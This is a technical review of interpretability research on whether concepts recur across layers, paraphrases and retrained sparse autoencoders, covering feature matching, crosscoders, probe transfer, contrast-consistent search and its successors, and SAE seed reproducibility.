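A concept that the model computes from other concepts may not resemble any of them. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, tested how often cosine similarity would miss this kind of computation. They used triples of latents from Pythia-160M: one in the residual stream after layer 7, one in the MLP output of layer 8, and a target in the residual stream after layer 8. They removed the MLP latent's contribution wherever that latent and the layer 7 latent were both active, and called the effect strong if the target changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

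Of 262,735 triples, 38,125 had a strong effect. In 88.0% of those, the target's cosine similarity with each of the other two latents was below 0.7, so a search with that threshold would have missed the connection. A threshold of 0.4 would still have missed 62.1%. High similarity was a fairly reliable sign of a strong effect, which occurred in 70.2% of triples where the MLP latent and the target scored at least 0.7.

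The evidence from a second model is weaker. In Gemma 3 4B, Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples. A threshold of 0.7 would have missed 53.6% of the strong effects, and a threshold of 0.4 would have missed 18.9%. Each experiment also covers only one step between layers and leaves out attention.

The researchers removed only what the MLP had added, so a latent that persisted from layer 7 to layer 8 would not count as a strong effect. The result therefore doesn't show that cosine similarity misses 88% of recurring concepts. A latent for Austin, for example, should have a different direction from the latents for Texas and for state capitals that helped produce it. The result is a problem for tracing where a concept came from, but much less of one for checking whether a concept is still there.

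### Matching latents by their contexts

Another way to compare latents is to look at the texts on which they are active. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, describe each latent by the tokens that activate it most strongly, weighting each token by the strength of the activation. To compare a latent at layer $A$ with one at layer $B$, they take the activations at both sets of tokens from layer $A$, so that the two latents are on the same footing. The distance between them is

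$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\, c(z_p, z_q),$$

where $z_p$ and $z_q$ are activations at the first and second latent's tokens, $c$ is the cost of moving weight from one to the other, and $\pi_{pq}$ is how much weight moves. This is the optimal transport problem, which asks for the cheapest way to turn one pile of earth into another. A latent active on "Paris" and "Rome" would be close to one active on "Madrid" and "Lisbon", although they share no tokens, provided that layer $A$ has similar activations at all four.

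A language model wrote a description of each latent and judged whether matched latents were similar. The table gives the percentage of sampled matches that passed. SAE Match and feature flow were each applied both directly and as chains of one-layer steps.

| Layers | Optimal transport | Feature flow, direct | Feature flow, chained | SAE Match, direct | SAE Match, chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
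| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | – | 55.6 | – |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 7.8 | 22.2 | 6.8 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 5.4 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | – | 17.2 | – |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 5.2 |

Optimal transport did best in every row, by very little in GPT-2 and by a lot in Gemma. The margins probably differ because Cao and colleagues used SAEs for the residual stream in GPT-2 and for the MLP outputs in Gemma. Directions persist in the residual stream by design, but each MLP output is a separate addition that doesn't contain the previous one, so there is no running sum to keep the directions aligned. The models and types of SAE also differ, but the drop from 66.2% to 20.4% between adjacent layers suggests that much of the success of cosine matching comes from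 the residual stream.

In GPT-2, chaining made the results for distant layers much worse, although it was meant to improve them. Errors accumulate along the chain. If each of the six steps from layer 5 to layer 11 were right 66.2% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would be right about 8% of the time, close to the 7.8% observed for feature flow. A long chain of individually plausible matches is therefore poor evidence that the first and last latents have anything in common.

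The scores are probably biased somewhat toward optimal transport, because the method compares the tokens that activate each latent, and the judge's descriptions came from those same tokens. Cao and colleagues also tested the methods without a judge by replacing each latent with its match and measuring the model's prediction error, but the results barely differed among the three methods. In a smaller experiment on latents for adding digits, volunteers preferred the optimal transport matches. Those latents all came from a single layer, so the experiment is better evidence for the similarity measure than for its use across layers.

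### One dictionary for every layer

Researchers don't need to match features across layers if all layers share a dictionary. Separate SAEs also tend to learn the same feature again at every layer, which makes a model look more complicated than it is. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical case in which two features persist through five layers and combine along the way into a third, which persists through the last three layers. Separate SAEs would use 13 latents for these three features. According to *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), cross-layer transcoders also avoid this duplication, so researchers can tell new features from those carried forward from earlier layers.

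A multi-layer SAE is the simplest shared dictionary. Lawson and colleagues trained a single SAE on activations from every layer, treating each layer's activation as a separate example. Each latent has one decoder direction for all layers, so a latent that is active at layers 3 and 9 counts as the same feature at both.

The researchers expected latents to become active at some layer and stay active in later layers. Over millions of tokens, latents were active at many layers. But on a single token, a latent was often active at only one layer, and which layer depended on the token. The variance over layers was about 100 times greater for pooled tokens than for a single token. Pooled data can therefore make a latent look persistent when it is only active at different layers on different tokens.

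This is consistent with the update equation because a vector can remain in the residual stream after its latent stops being active. The SAEs kept only the 32 highest-scoring latents at each layer, so a direction with constant strength would drop out once later layers had written enough stronger ones, just as small changes in wording can push a latent below the cutoff. To account for the possibility that the model uses a different set of directions at each layer, Lawson and colleagues also applied a linear correction borrowed from a method for reading predictions out of middle layers. The results hardly changed.

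Crosscoders allow for such a change of direction from the start. A crosscoder reads the activations $a^{\ell}$ from all layers at once and computes a single value for each latent:

$$f(x) = \operatorname{ReLU}\left(\sum_{\ell} W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, a^{\ell}(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{a}^{\ell}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell} f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}.$$

Because $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}$ differs between layers, a latent can have one direction at layer 3 and another at layer 9. It counts as the same feature at both layers because it is active on the same inputs.

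In an 18-layer model, most crosscoder latents were strongest at one layer and faded gradually on either side. Their directions were much more stable than chance would predict but still drifted substantially, even across layers where the latent remained strong. Lindsey and colleagues, who describe the work as preliminary, take this as a sign that the model does more than passively carry these features along. The gradual growth could mean that several layers build a feature together, or that one layer creates it and the next amplifies it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also distinguishes a feature that several layers form jointly from one that merely persists.

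A crosscoder can also overstate how many layers a feature occupies. The latent's value is a sum over layers, and one term can dominate it. A latent can therefore have a large decoder weight at layer 9, and help predict activations there, even if its value comes almost entirely from layer 3. *fmxcoders* (2026) found that in standard crosscoders, decoder weights were spread evenly over the layers, but on average only one or two layers effectively determined whether a latent was active.

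Latents that drew on several layers tended to detect concepts, such as US states and cities, negative words or verbs of advocacy, while those that depended on one or two layers mostly responded to types of character and punctuation-like tokens. The proposed remedy hides randomly chosen layers during training, so that a latent can't rely on just one, and restricts how freely its weights can vary between layers. In four models, this roughly doubled the measure of how many layers a latent draws on. It also yielded 1,200 to 3,300 latents per model that a language model classified as being about meaning, around ten times as many as a standard crosscoder. The greater use of several layers is expected, because the training forces it, but the training doesn't reward latents for being about meaning, so the link between the two is informative.

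### What persists may be a word

A token's starting vector normally stays in the residual stream, so we would expect the most persistent latents to stand for particular words. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, provide some evidence of this. They matched latents in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small, measured how far each pair's similarity exceeded that of random vectors, and compared the automatic descriptions of the two latents. The descriptions had an average similarity of 0.682 for the most persistent pairs and 0.157 for the least persistent. In Gemma 2 2B, the averages were 0.61 and 0.32.

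The researchers conclude that latents with stable directions also have stable meanings. But when they inspected the most persistent GPT-2 pairs by hand, they found overwhelmingly latents for a single proper name, such as "Cruz", "Matt" or "Scott". Two descriptions that mention "Scott" will be similar whether the latents track a person or only the written name. Their other measurements suggest the latents track the written name. The directions of single-token latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.67 with the starting vector of their token, compared with 0.39 for other latents. Single-token latents also persisted better from the first layer to the second.

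The observation about names comes from manual inspection and is hard to reconcile with the paper's counts. Under the formal definition, GPT-2 small has only two single-token latents at layer 5 and two at layer 6, the layers the examples come from. Either very few pairs were this persistent, or the researchers used a looser standard when inspecting them. Even so, the averages can't be used as evidence of persistent abstractions. Such evidence would require a persistent "Scott" latent to be active too on a description of the explorer that never names him.

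A residual stream carries information forward by default, but the first layers can add enough to change most of the latents a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds. Between the first and second layers of GPT-2 small, 86.8% of latents had no close counterpart, compared with 16.0% between the second and third.

### Moving a probe to another layer

Linear probes offer a test that doesn't depend on an SAE. A researcher trains a probe at one layer and applies it unchanged at another. If it still predicts the concept, information about the concept is available along the same directions at both layers.

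Numbers pass this test remarkably well. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, built a probe around earlier evidence that models represent a number as a combination of waves. Its score for each possible value $r$ from 0 to 999 is

$$\text{score}(r) = \sum_k a_k \sin(\phi_k + \omega_k r)\,(Wx)_k.$$

Each term is a wave that repeats as $r$ increases, like the hand of a clock, so it takes several waves with different speeds to identify a single value of $r$. Training adjusts the matrix $W$ and the size, starting point and speed of each wave.

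The researchers placed numbers in ordinary sentences about time, arithmetic, medicine and cooking, and tested the probes on numbers left out of training. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained at almost any layer worked at almost any other, except the first and last. When they trained probes on all layers but one and tested them on the missing layer, accuracy was close to 100% at every intermediate layer of six models. This second test is easier than it looks because the layers on either side of the missing one have nearly the same activations.

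Štefánik and colleagues credit the consistency mainly to the residual stream. They add that models have no obvious need to keep the wave pattern at every layer, and that earlier work found little influence of the input token on late activations. But the probe reads the activation at the number itself, and the token's starting vector already contains a wave pattern, so the simplest explanation is that this pattern persists through the layers. The result shows a constant direction, but the probe would also have to work on "a dozen" to show a constant concept of 12.

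Preferences behave differently, perhaps because no token contains them at the start and the model has to compute them. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict how strongly a model prefers different options. Probes from layers 29 to 59 pointed in similar directions, and a probe from any layer from 26 onward predicted well at any other layer in that range. Probes from layers 2 to 17 were nearly at right angles to the later ones and transferred poorly. The paper's description of a single preference direction that is stable across most of the network seems right for the later layers, but the early probes were detecting something else, which might be a different code for preferences or just words that tend to go with them.

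### Directions that rotate

Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, studies what happens between those two states, when a concept is becoming easier to separate. At each layer, Henry compares sentences that express a concept with sentences that don't. If $\bar h_+$ and $\bar h_-$ are the average activations of the two groups and $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ describe the variation within them, the separation at layer $\ell$ is

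$$S(\ell) = \frac{\lVert \bar h_+ - \bar h_- \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_+ + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_-\right)}}.$$

A concept allocation zone is a stretch of layers around a peak in this curve, from one low point to the next. The central claim of *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) is that a concept forms over a range of layers rather than at a single one. This is partly true by definition, because the zones together cover every layer of the model. The finding that the curve often has several peaks is more informative. Across the 17 concepts (such as sarcasm, negation and urgency) and 29 models in the paper, a concept had 2.2 zones per model on average.

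That paper also follows the direction from $\bar h_-$ to $\bar h_+$ through each zone. The directions at a zone's first and last layers had an average cosine similarity of only 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. To check for noise, Henry split the sentences in half and estimated the direction separately from each half. In seven models, the two estimates had an average similarity of 0.970, far above 0.285.

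But the check used the layer where separation was highest, and Henry acknowledges that estimates at the start of a zone are likely to be noisier. If the two halves agreed at only 0.4 there, even a direction that never moved would score only about 0.75 when estimated from all the sentences. The result also depends on how finely the method divides the layers, since longer zones leave more room for rotation. The direction probably rotates a good deal, but 0.285 isn't a precise measure of how much.

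Rotation may seem incompatible with a residual stream that keeps whatever a layer writes. It isn't, because the direction between two averages can turn without anything being removed. Suppose the difference between "small" and "large" sentences is $(1, 0)$ at layer 10. By layer 20, one of two things might have happened:

| What the later layers do | Difference at layer 20 | Cosine with layer 10 | Does the layer 10 probe still work? |
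|---|---|---|---|
| Add a second component | (1, 3.4) | 0.28 | Yes, if other variation along it hasn't grown |
| Cancel the first component and write a second | (0, 3.4) | 0 | No |

In the first case, the old direction still carries the information, but a larger new component dominates the average. In the second, the same content is encoded differently, so only a probe retrained at layer 20 would find it. Henry's average of 0.285 is close to the first case, though a mixture of the two could also produce it. Applying the early probe to the later layer without retraining would distinguish them. A model can still use content whose encoding changes because each layer has its own weights and can learn to read whatever direction is in use at that depth.

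A probe retrained at each layer can succeed at every layer even if the early layers represent only words typical of the concept and the concept itself appears later. Researchers can conclude that an early and a late layer both represent the concept only if the probes at both layers pass the same tests, with new wordings and with controls that share the words but not the meaning.

Henry first proposed that the best place to read a concept is the layer just after a zone, where the direction has settled. Removing the direction there weakened the final separation more than removing it at the peak in 341 of 493 cases. The second version of the paper added a corrected control that compared those layers with others at a similar depth. Removing the direction just after the zone had the larger effect in only 263 cases, which is no better than chance. The earlier advantage came from intervening later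 in the model, when fewer layers remain to restore the concept.

Rotation also affects comparisons between surface forms. If the direction for smallness rotates by 70 degrees between layers 10 and 20, then "small" at layer 10 and "petit" at layer 20 can look almost unrelated even in a model that treats the two words identically. Comparing them at the same layer avoids this, and the middle layers are a natural choice because translations overlap most there. A direction found there may still be missing ten layers later, but that alone doesn't mean the model has lost the concept.

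## Finding recurring concepts without labels

Henry had to choose 17 concepts and collect sentences with and without each one before measuring anything. Most of the tests so far began in a similar way, which limits them to concepts someone has already thought of. An alternative is to look for whatever recurs when the surface form changes and name it afterwards.

Searches "without labels" still differ a lot in how much a person has told them.

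| What the researcher supplies | Example | Method that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| A concept label for each input | "This text is about something small" | Linear probe |
| The knowledge that two inputs match | A sentence and its French translation | SAE with a reward for overlap |
| A logical relation between inputs | A statement and its negation | Contrast-consistent search |
| Only the inputs | A large collection of text | Ordinary SAE, principal component analysis |

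A paraphrase or translation pair is a weak label, because someone decided that the two texts mean the same thing. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) calls this match pairing. It gives the example that collecting photographs of different people wearing the same glasses is easier than defining labels for styles of glasses. A match contains less information than a label because it doesn't specify the value the two inputs share, but a person still has to know that they share it.

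Even a plain collection of inputs reflects human choices. Lao (2026), in *Position*, makes this argument about computer vision: an object is often in the center of a picture because a photographer put it there and someone else chose to include the picture. Lao wants researchers to disclose such choices. Collections of text reflect human choices too. If every bridge in the collection is famous, an SAE is unlikely to learn separate latents for bridges and famous bridges.

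Matched pairs also can't isolate a single concept. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma et al., 2021) assumes that each input comes from content, which two matched inputs share, and style, which can differ between them. It proves that, under certain conditions, training a network to represent both inputs alike recovers the content, but only as a block and up to an invertible function. For paraphrases of "The small dog slept", that block includes smallness, dogs and sleeping, possibly mixed together.

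Combining several kinds of pairs can help isolate a single concept. Shu and colleagues use drawings that vary in size, shape and color. They prove that if a model's coordinates 1 and 2 together fix the size and shape, and coordinates 2 and 3 together fix the shape and color, then coordinate 2 must fix the shape by itself. To isolate smallness, one could combine pairs that share only smallness and dogs with pairs that share only smallness and sleeping, but whoever chose those pairs would already have smallness in mind.

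### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used a logical relation instead of a match. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction that represents truth, using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It has four steps:

1. Answer each question both ways, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$).
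2. Record the model's activation at the last token of each text.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation.
4. Train a linear probe with an output $p$ between 0 and 1 to minimize the average of

$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+), p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The third step, normalization, matters because the two texts differ most obviously in their last word. Suppose activations had only two coordinates, one for the answer word (5 for "Yes", −5 for "No") and one for truth (1 or −1).

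| Text | Activation | After normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (−5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Are snakes mammals? Yes | (5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Are snakes mammals? No | (−5, 1) | (0, 1) |

Without normalization, a probe that read only the first coordinate could give 0.99 to every "Yes" and 0.01 to every "No". Its loss would be almost zero, although it would answer "Yes" to everything. Normalization sets that coordinate to zero, so only the information about truth remains.

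The loss has a consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and a confidence term, which is small when at least one of them is near 0. Here are four possible outputs for the question about cats:

| $p$ for "Yes" | $p$ for "No" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
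| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The confidence term penalizes a probe that gives both answers a probability near 0.5, and the consistency term penalizes one that gives both a low probability. The last two rows have the same loss even though only one of them is right about cats. CCS doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported whichever orientation was more accurate on the test set, which uses a very small amount of information from the labels.

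Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate after a correction for bias toward one answer, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. A CCS probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% when applied to other datasets, some with different subjects and different answer words. This is evidence that a similar direction recurs across tasks.

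The logical condition may have contributed little to these results. Burns and colleagues also tested a method with no consistency term, which took the difference between the two activations in each pair and used the direction along which these differences varied most. It scored 70.1%. Schouten and Bloem (*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, 2025) trained probes on Llama 2 7B with one term at a time, on five datasets where CCS works well. Accuracy was 81% to 100% with the confidence term alone and 60% to 70% with the consistency term alone.

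Schouten and Bloem explain that along a direction where activations hardly vary, a probe outputs about 0.5 for every input, which is perfectly consistent but useless. The confidence term favors directions with high variation, and in contrast pairs the largest variation is often the difference built into the pairs. They suggest measuring consistency relative to how much the activations vary along a direction. Their version matched CCS in accuracy without depending on the probe's random starting values.

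### Adding paraphrases

In 2023, a team at EleutherAI, an AI research group, and elsewhere added paraphrases to this approach. Their method is called VINC, for variance, invariance and negative covariance. Let $s = w \cdot x$ be an activation's score along a direction $w$ of length 1, and let $\bar s^+$ and $\bar s^-$ be the average scores for all paraphrases of a statement and of its negation. VINC looks for the $w$ that maximizes

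$$\alpha\left[\text{Var}(\bar s^+) + \text{Var}(\bar s^-)\right] - \beta V_{\text{para}} - 2\gamma\,\text{Cov}(\bar s^+, \bar s^-),$$

where $V_{\text{para}}$ is how much the score varies among paraphrases of the same text, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weight of each term. The $\alpha$ term rewards a direction that gives different statements different scores. The $\beta$ term rewards one that gives paraphrases the same score, and the $\gamma$ term rewards one that gives a statement and its negation opposite scores. An optional fourth term uses labels to reward a large difference between the average true and the average false statement.

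| What a direction tracks | Differs between statements | Same for paraphrases | Opposite for negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal tone | a little | no | no |
| Topic | yes | yes | no |
| Truth | yes | yes | yes |
| What most people believe | yes | yes | yes |

With paraphrases alone, the search could find a direction that tracks topic, and the negations rule this out. If $\alpha = \gamma$ and $\beta = 0$, the objective becomes $\text{Var}(\bar s^+ - \bar s^-)$, which is zero for a direction that tracks only topic, because a statement and its negation share a topic. The simpler method of Burns and colleagues maximizes the same quantity, so it already rewards giving a statement and its negation opposite scores, which may be why its results were so close to those of CCS.

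EleutherAI tested VINC on models that make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" is in the prompt, taken from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They trained probes on easy questions in truthful contexts and tested them on harder questions in Bob's contexts. The best settings had an average AUC of 0.648 across all layers, compared with 0.63 for labels alone and 0.611 for variance and negation without paraphrases.

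Those best settings included variance and left out negation, which hurt performance on average across all layers. EleutherAI concluded that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful" and called the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful. The 0.648 is the best result from a search over many settings, so even the small advantage is probably somewhat inflated. However, the test was not ideal for VINC, because the probes read activations at a token position that the models' fine-tuning had not covered.

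### Other features satisfy the same conditions

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss doesn't single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property $h$ of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Define a probe by

$$p(x^+) = h, \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h.$$

The two probabilities always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. A second proof starts from any trained probe. Wherever the probe's answer differs from some arbitrary set of answers, it replaces $p$ with $1-p$ for both texts in the pair. With a version of the confidence term that treats 0 and 1 alike, the new probe gives the arbitrary answers and has exactly the same loss as the original.

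These proofs show that such probes exist, but the probes might not be linear, or training might never find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments. In one, they asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether movie reviews were positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt. The accuracy of CCS and two other unsupervised methods on the reviews fell to chance (50%). Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their starting values, separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

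The added word alone could not have satisfied the consistency term, because it is the same in both halves of a pair. The probes must have used a combination, such as "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed". The model's activations therefore seem to contain many more candidate concepts than the obvious ones.

In a more realistic version, the prompt included a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", with her opinion chosen at random. The unsupervised methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a simpler explanation, that the probe only detects whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word in the answer. In another experiment, the examples in the prompt showed Alice always answering wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then matched her wrong answers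 about companies, though they did fairly well on other topics.

Two of the methods still did well on a topic classification dataset when the prompts contained "Banana" and "Shed". In a model trained to follow instructions, the probes tracked Alice's opinion only after it was repeated several times. What the methods find seems to depend on which feature is most prominent in a particular model's activations.

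### Attempts to answer the objection

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove the distraction by grouping similar contrast pairs and normalizing each group separately. If the "Banana" pairs form one group and the "Shed" pairs another, this should remove the difference between them. The method requires the distracting feature to form clear groups, and even then the next most prominent feature might not be truth.

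Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to answer the objection with a stronger condition. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels $y_i$ with a high value of

$$\alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labeled examples}) - (\text{number of contradictions}).$$

The first part of ICM's score, mutual predictability, is high if the model can predict each label from the others. On TruthfulQA, ICM reached 90.9% accuracy, compared with 63.0% for CCS and 92.0% for training on the correct labels. ICM uses the model's predictions instead of its activations, so even perfect accuracy would not show that an internal state recurs.

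Some of that 90.9% may come from the labels. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, point out that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA uses information about which answers to a question are both true or both false. If the model correctly labels one obviously false answer, the rule can determine the labels of the others. They also found that much simpler methods performed nearly as well as ICM on several datasets, and they had trouble reproducing ICM. In one attempt, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to 46%. A probe based on mutual predictability, which uses activations unlike ICM, performed about as well as CCS.

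Mutual predictability also doesn't solve the original problem, because labels for whether Alice agrees are as predictable from one another as labels for truth. Wen and colleagues found a related limit. When they defined the better of two poems as the one that mentions the sun, ICM did no better than chance, since nothing about judging poems would suggest that rule. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) interprets ICM and similar methods as favoring labels that the pretrained model can describe briefly, but the concept a researcher wants may not have the shortest description.

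Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test since then in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested several methods on Llama 3.1 8B, including CCS, principal component analysis and a less compute-intensive relative of ICM. When the prompt for a math problem included a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods' scores fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered scores by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two.

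They also used statements by politicians and others, each labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly every method still followed political leaning more closely, including a probe trained with labels on an easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers. Combining several unsupervised probes, or mixing in labels from the easier task, sometimes helped, but not reliably. On a real task without labels, researchers would have no accuracy figure with which to detect such a failure.

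### How far an invariance condition narrows the search

Ten statements in five wordings each make 50 texts, and there are $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, ways to label them true or false. If all five wordings of a statement must have the same label, only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways remain. Adding the statements' negations doesn't reduce that number, because each negation takes the opposite label from its statement.

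Paraphrase invariance eliminates all but about one in a trillion of the possible labelings, but 1,024 remain, including truth, popular opinion and many arbitrary labelings. With thousands of dimensions and so few texts, a linear probe can usually express all 1,024. More texts would make most of the arbitrary labelings harder to express, but not an alternative to truth that the model also represents, such as popular opinion.

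### A procedure for an unlabeled search

A search without labels can still provide good evidence that some state recurs, as long as the researcher doesn't use the same data to find the state and to test it. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Find candidates in one set of texts, for example the latents of an SAE. Fix the layer, the activation threshold and the list of candidates before looking at any matched inputs.
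2. Match inputs by a criterion that doesn't involve the model's activations, such as translations or captions written by people. If the researcher pairs texts because the model's activations for them are similar, some candidates will recur by construction.
3. Test the candidates on new texts, in forms that were not part of the first step. Compare each candidate with an unrelated-pair baseline that includes some inputs on the same topic.
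4. Correct for the number of candidates.

Correcting for the number of latents tested makes a large difference with SAEs. If a dictionary has 16,384 latents and none recurs, testing each one separately at the 5% level will produce about 819 false positives. Dividing the 5% by the number of latents gives a threshold of about 0.000003, which a permutation test would need over 300,000 shuffles to reach.

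A researcher can reduce the computation by using half of the matched pairs to select the 50 most promising latents and testing only those on the other half. The threshold is then $0.05/50 = 0.001$, which 999 shuffles can reach. The correction that Gröger and colleagues use for searches over layers would also work for latents. With either method, the count has to include everything the researcher tried, so a search over ten layers with SAEs of this size counts as 163,840 candidates. Neither method tests whether a candidate would also appear in a retrained SAE.

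The candidates that pass recur across forms but don't yet have reliable names. Labels are most useful at this point, on a few inputs chosen to separate the remaining interpretations, such as the plank across a ditch and the Eiffel Tower. If 100 candidates remain and each labeled input rules out half of them, seven labels are enough to select one. Researchers should report those labels and who decided which inputs matched.

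## Whether the same features reappear when the autoencoder is retrained

An unlabeled search produces a list of latents from one SAE. Retraining the SAE on the same activations from different random starting values (a different seed) gives a different list. If a latent labeled "smallness" is on the first list but has no counterpart on the second, it may reflect how one training run happened to divide up the activations.

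A latent can recur across paraphrases even if the model has no use for the latent's encoder direction. A latent is active when an activation lies far enough along that direction. If a sentence and its paraphrase produce nearly the same activation, the two activations lie at nearly the same point along any direction, including one chosen at random. Recurrence therefore shows only that the model's activations for the two sentences are similar in some respect.

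### Matching latents between runs

Researchers first have to match latents between the two SAEs, as they do between layers, usually by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. They can also run both SAEs on the same text and correlate the values of a latent from each over its tokens, which compares when the latents are active and ignores their directions.

Researchers can let several latents share a closest partner or require one-to-one pairing, but in practice the choice matters little. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the two rules selected almost the same latents, with a Jaccard overlap of 0.978.

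A match usually counts if the cosine similarity is at least 0.7. This is far above chance, since the closest of 16,384 random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small would typically have a similarity of about 0.14. One way to score reproducibility is to report the share of latents with a match. Another is to average the similarity over all matched pairs:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\cos\left(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|,$$

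where $d_i$ and $d'_j$ are the decoder directions of the two SAEs and $\pi$ is a one-to-one pairing. Gerasimov and colleagues instead give each latent its own score. They compare one SAE with $N$ retrained copies and calculate the share of copies that contain a match:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\max_j \cos\left(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\right) \geq 0.7\right].$$

### The dispute over seeds

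In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 32,768 latents each on an MLP of Pythia 160M. The SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random seeds. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same latent in the other SAE, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared, and 30% were in a larger SAE for Llama 3 8B.

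A latent could have an accurate description and still lack a counterpart in the other SAE. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well (score 0.87). The closest available latent in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations, but not a list of the features the model uses.

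They also mention learning from the team at Google DeepMind that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. The latents that Balagansky and colleagues matched across layers may therefore correspond partly because they had the same starting values.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, were more optimistic. They want researchers to routinely report consistency between runs, and they reached an average similarity of 0.80 with TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M. This average can be compatible with less optimistic results. If 70% of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.45, the average would be 0.80 even though 30% of the latents had no real counterpart. Song and colleagues also used an SAE half as wide and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency.

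Their experiments with artificial data show why disagreement between runs is hard to interpret. When the SAE had 160 latents for 80 true directions, the average similarity between the true directions and their best matches was 0.95, but the similarity between two runs was only 0.77. Both SAEs had recovered nearly all the true directions, and they differed in how they used the spare latents. With 80 latents for 800 true directions, similarity was lower both to the true directions (0.75) and between runs (0.60). Low consistency can therefore result from an SAE that is either too wide or too narrow.

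The two papers disagree on which SAEs are most reproducible. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU than with TopK, while Song and colleagues found TopK the most consistent, partly because their ReLU SAEs had many rarely active latents that lowered the average. Gerasimov and colleagues side with Paulo and Belrose, but their results also show a cost. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of retrained SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. These are their figures for layer 7 of GPT-2:

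| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
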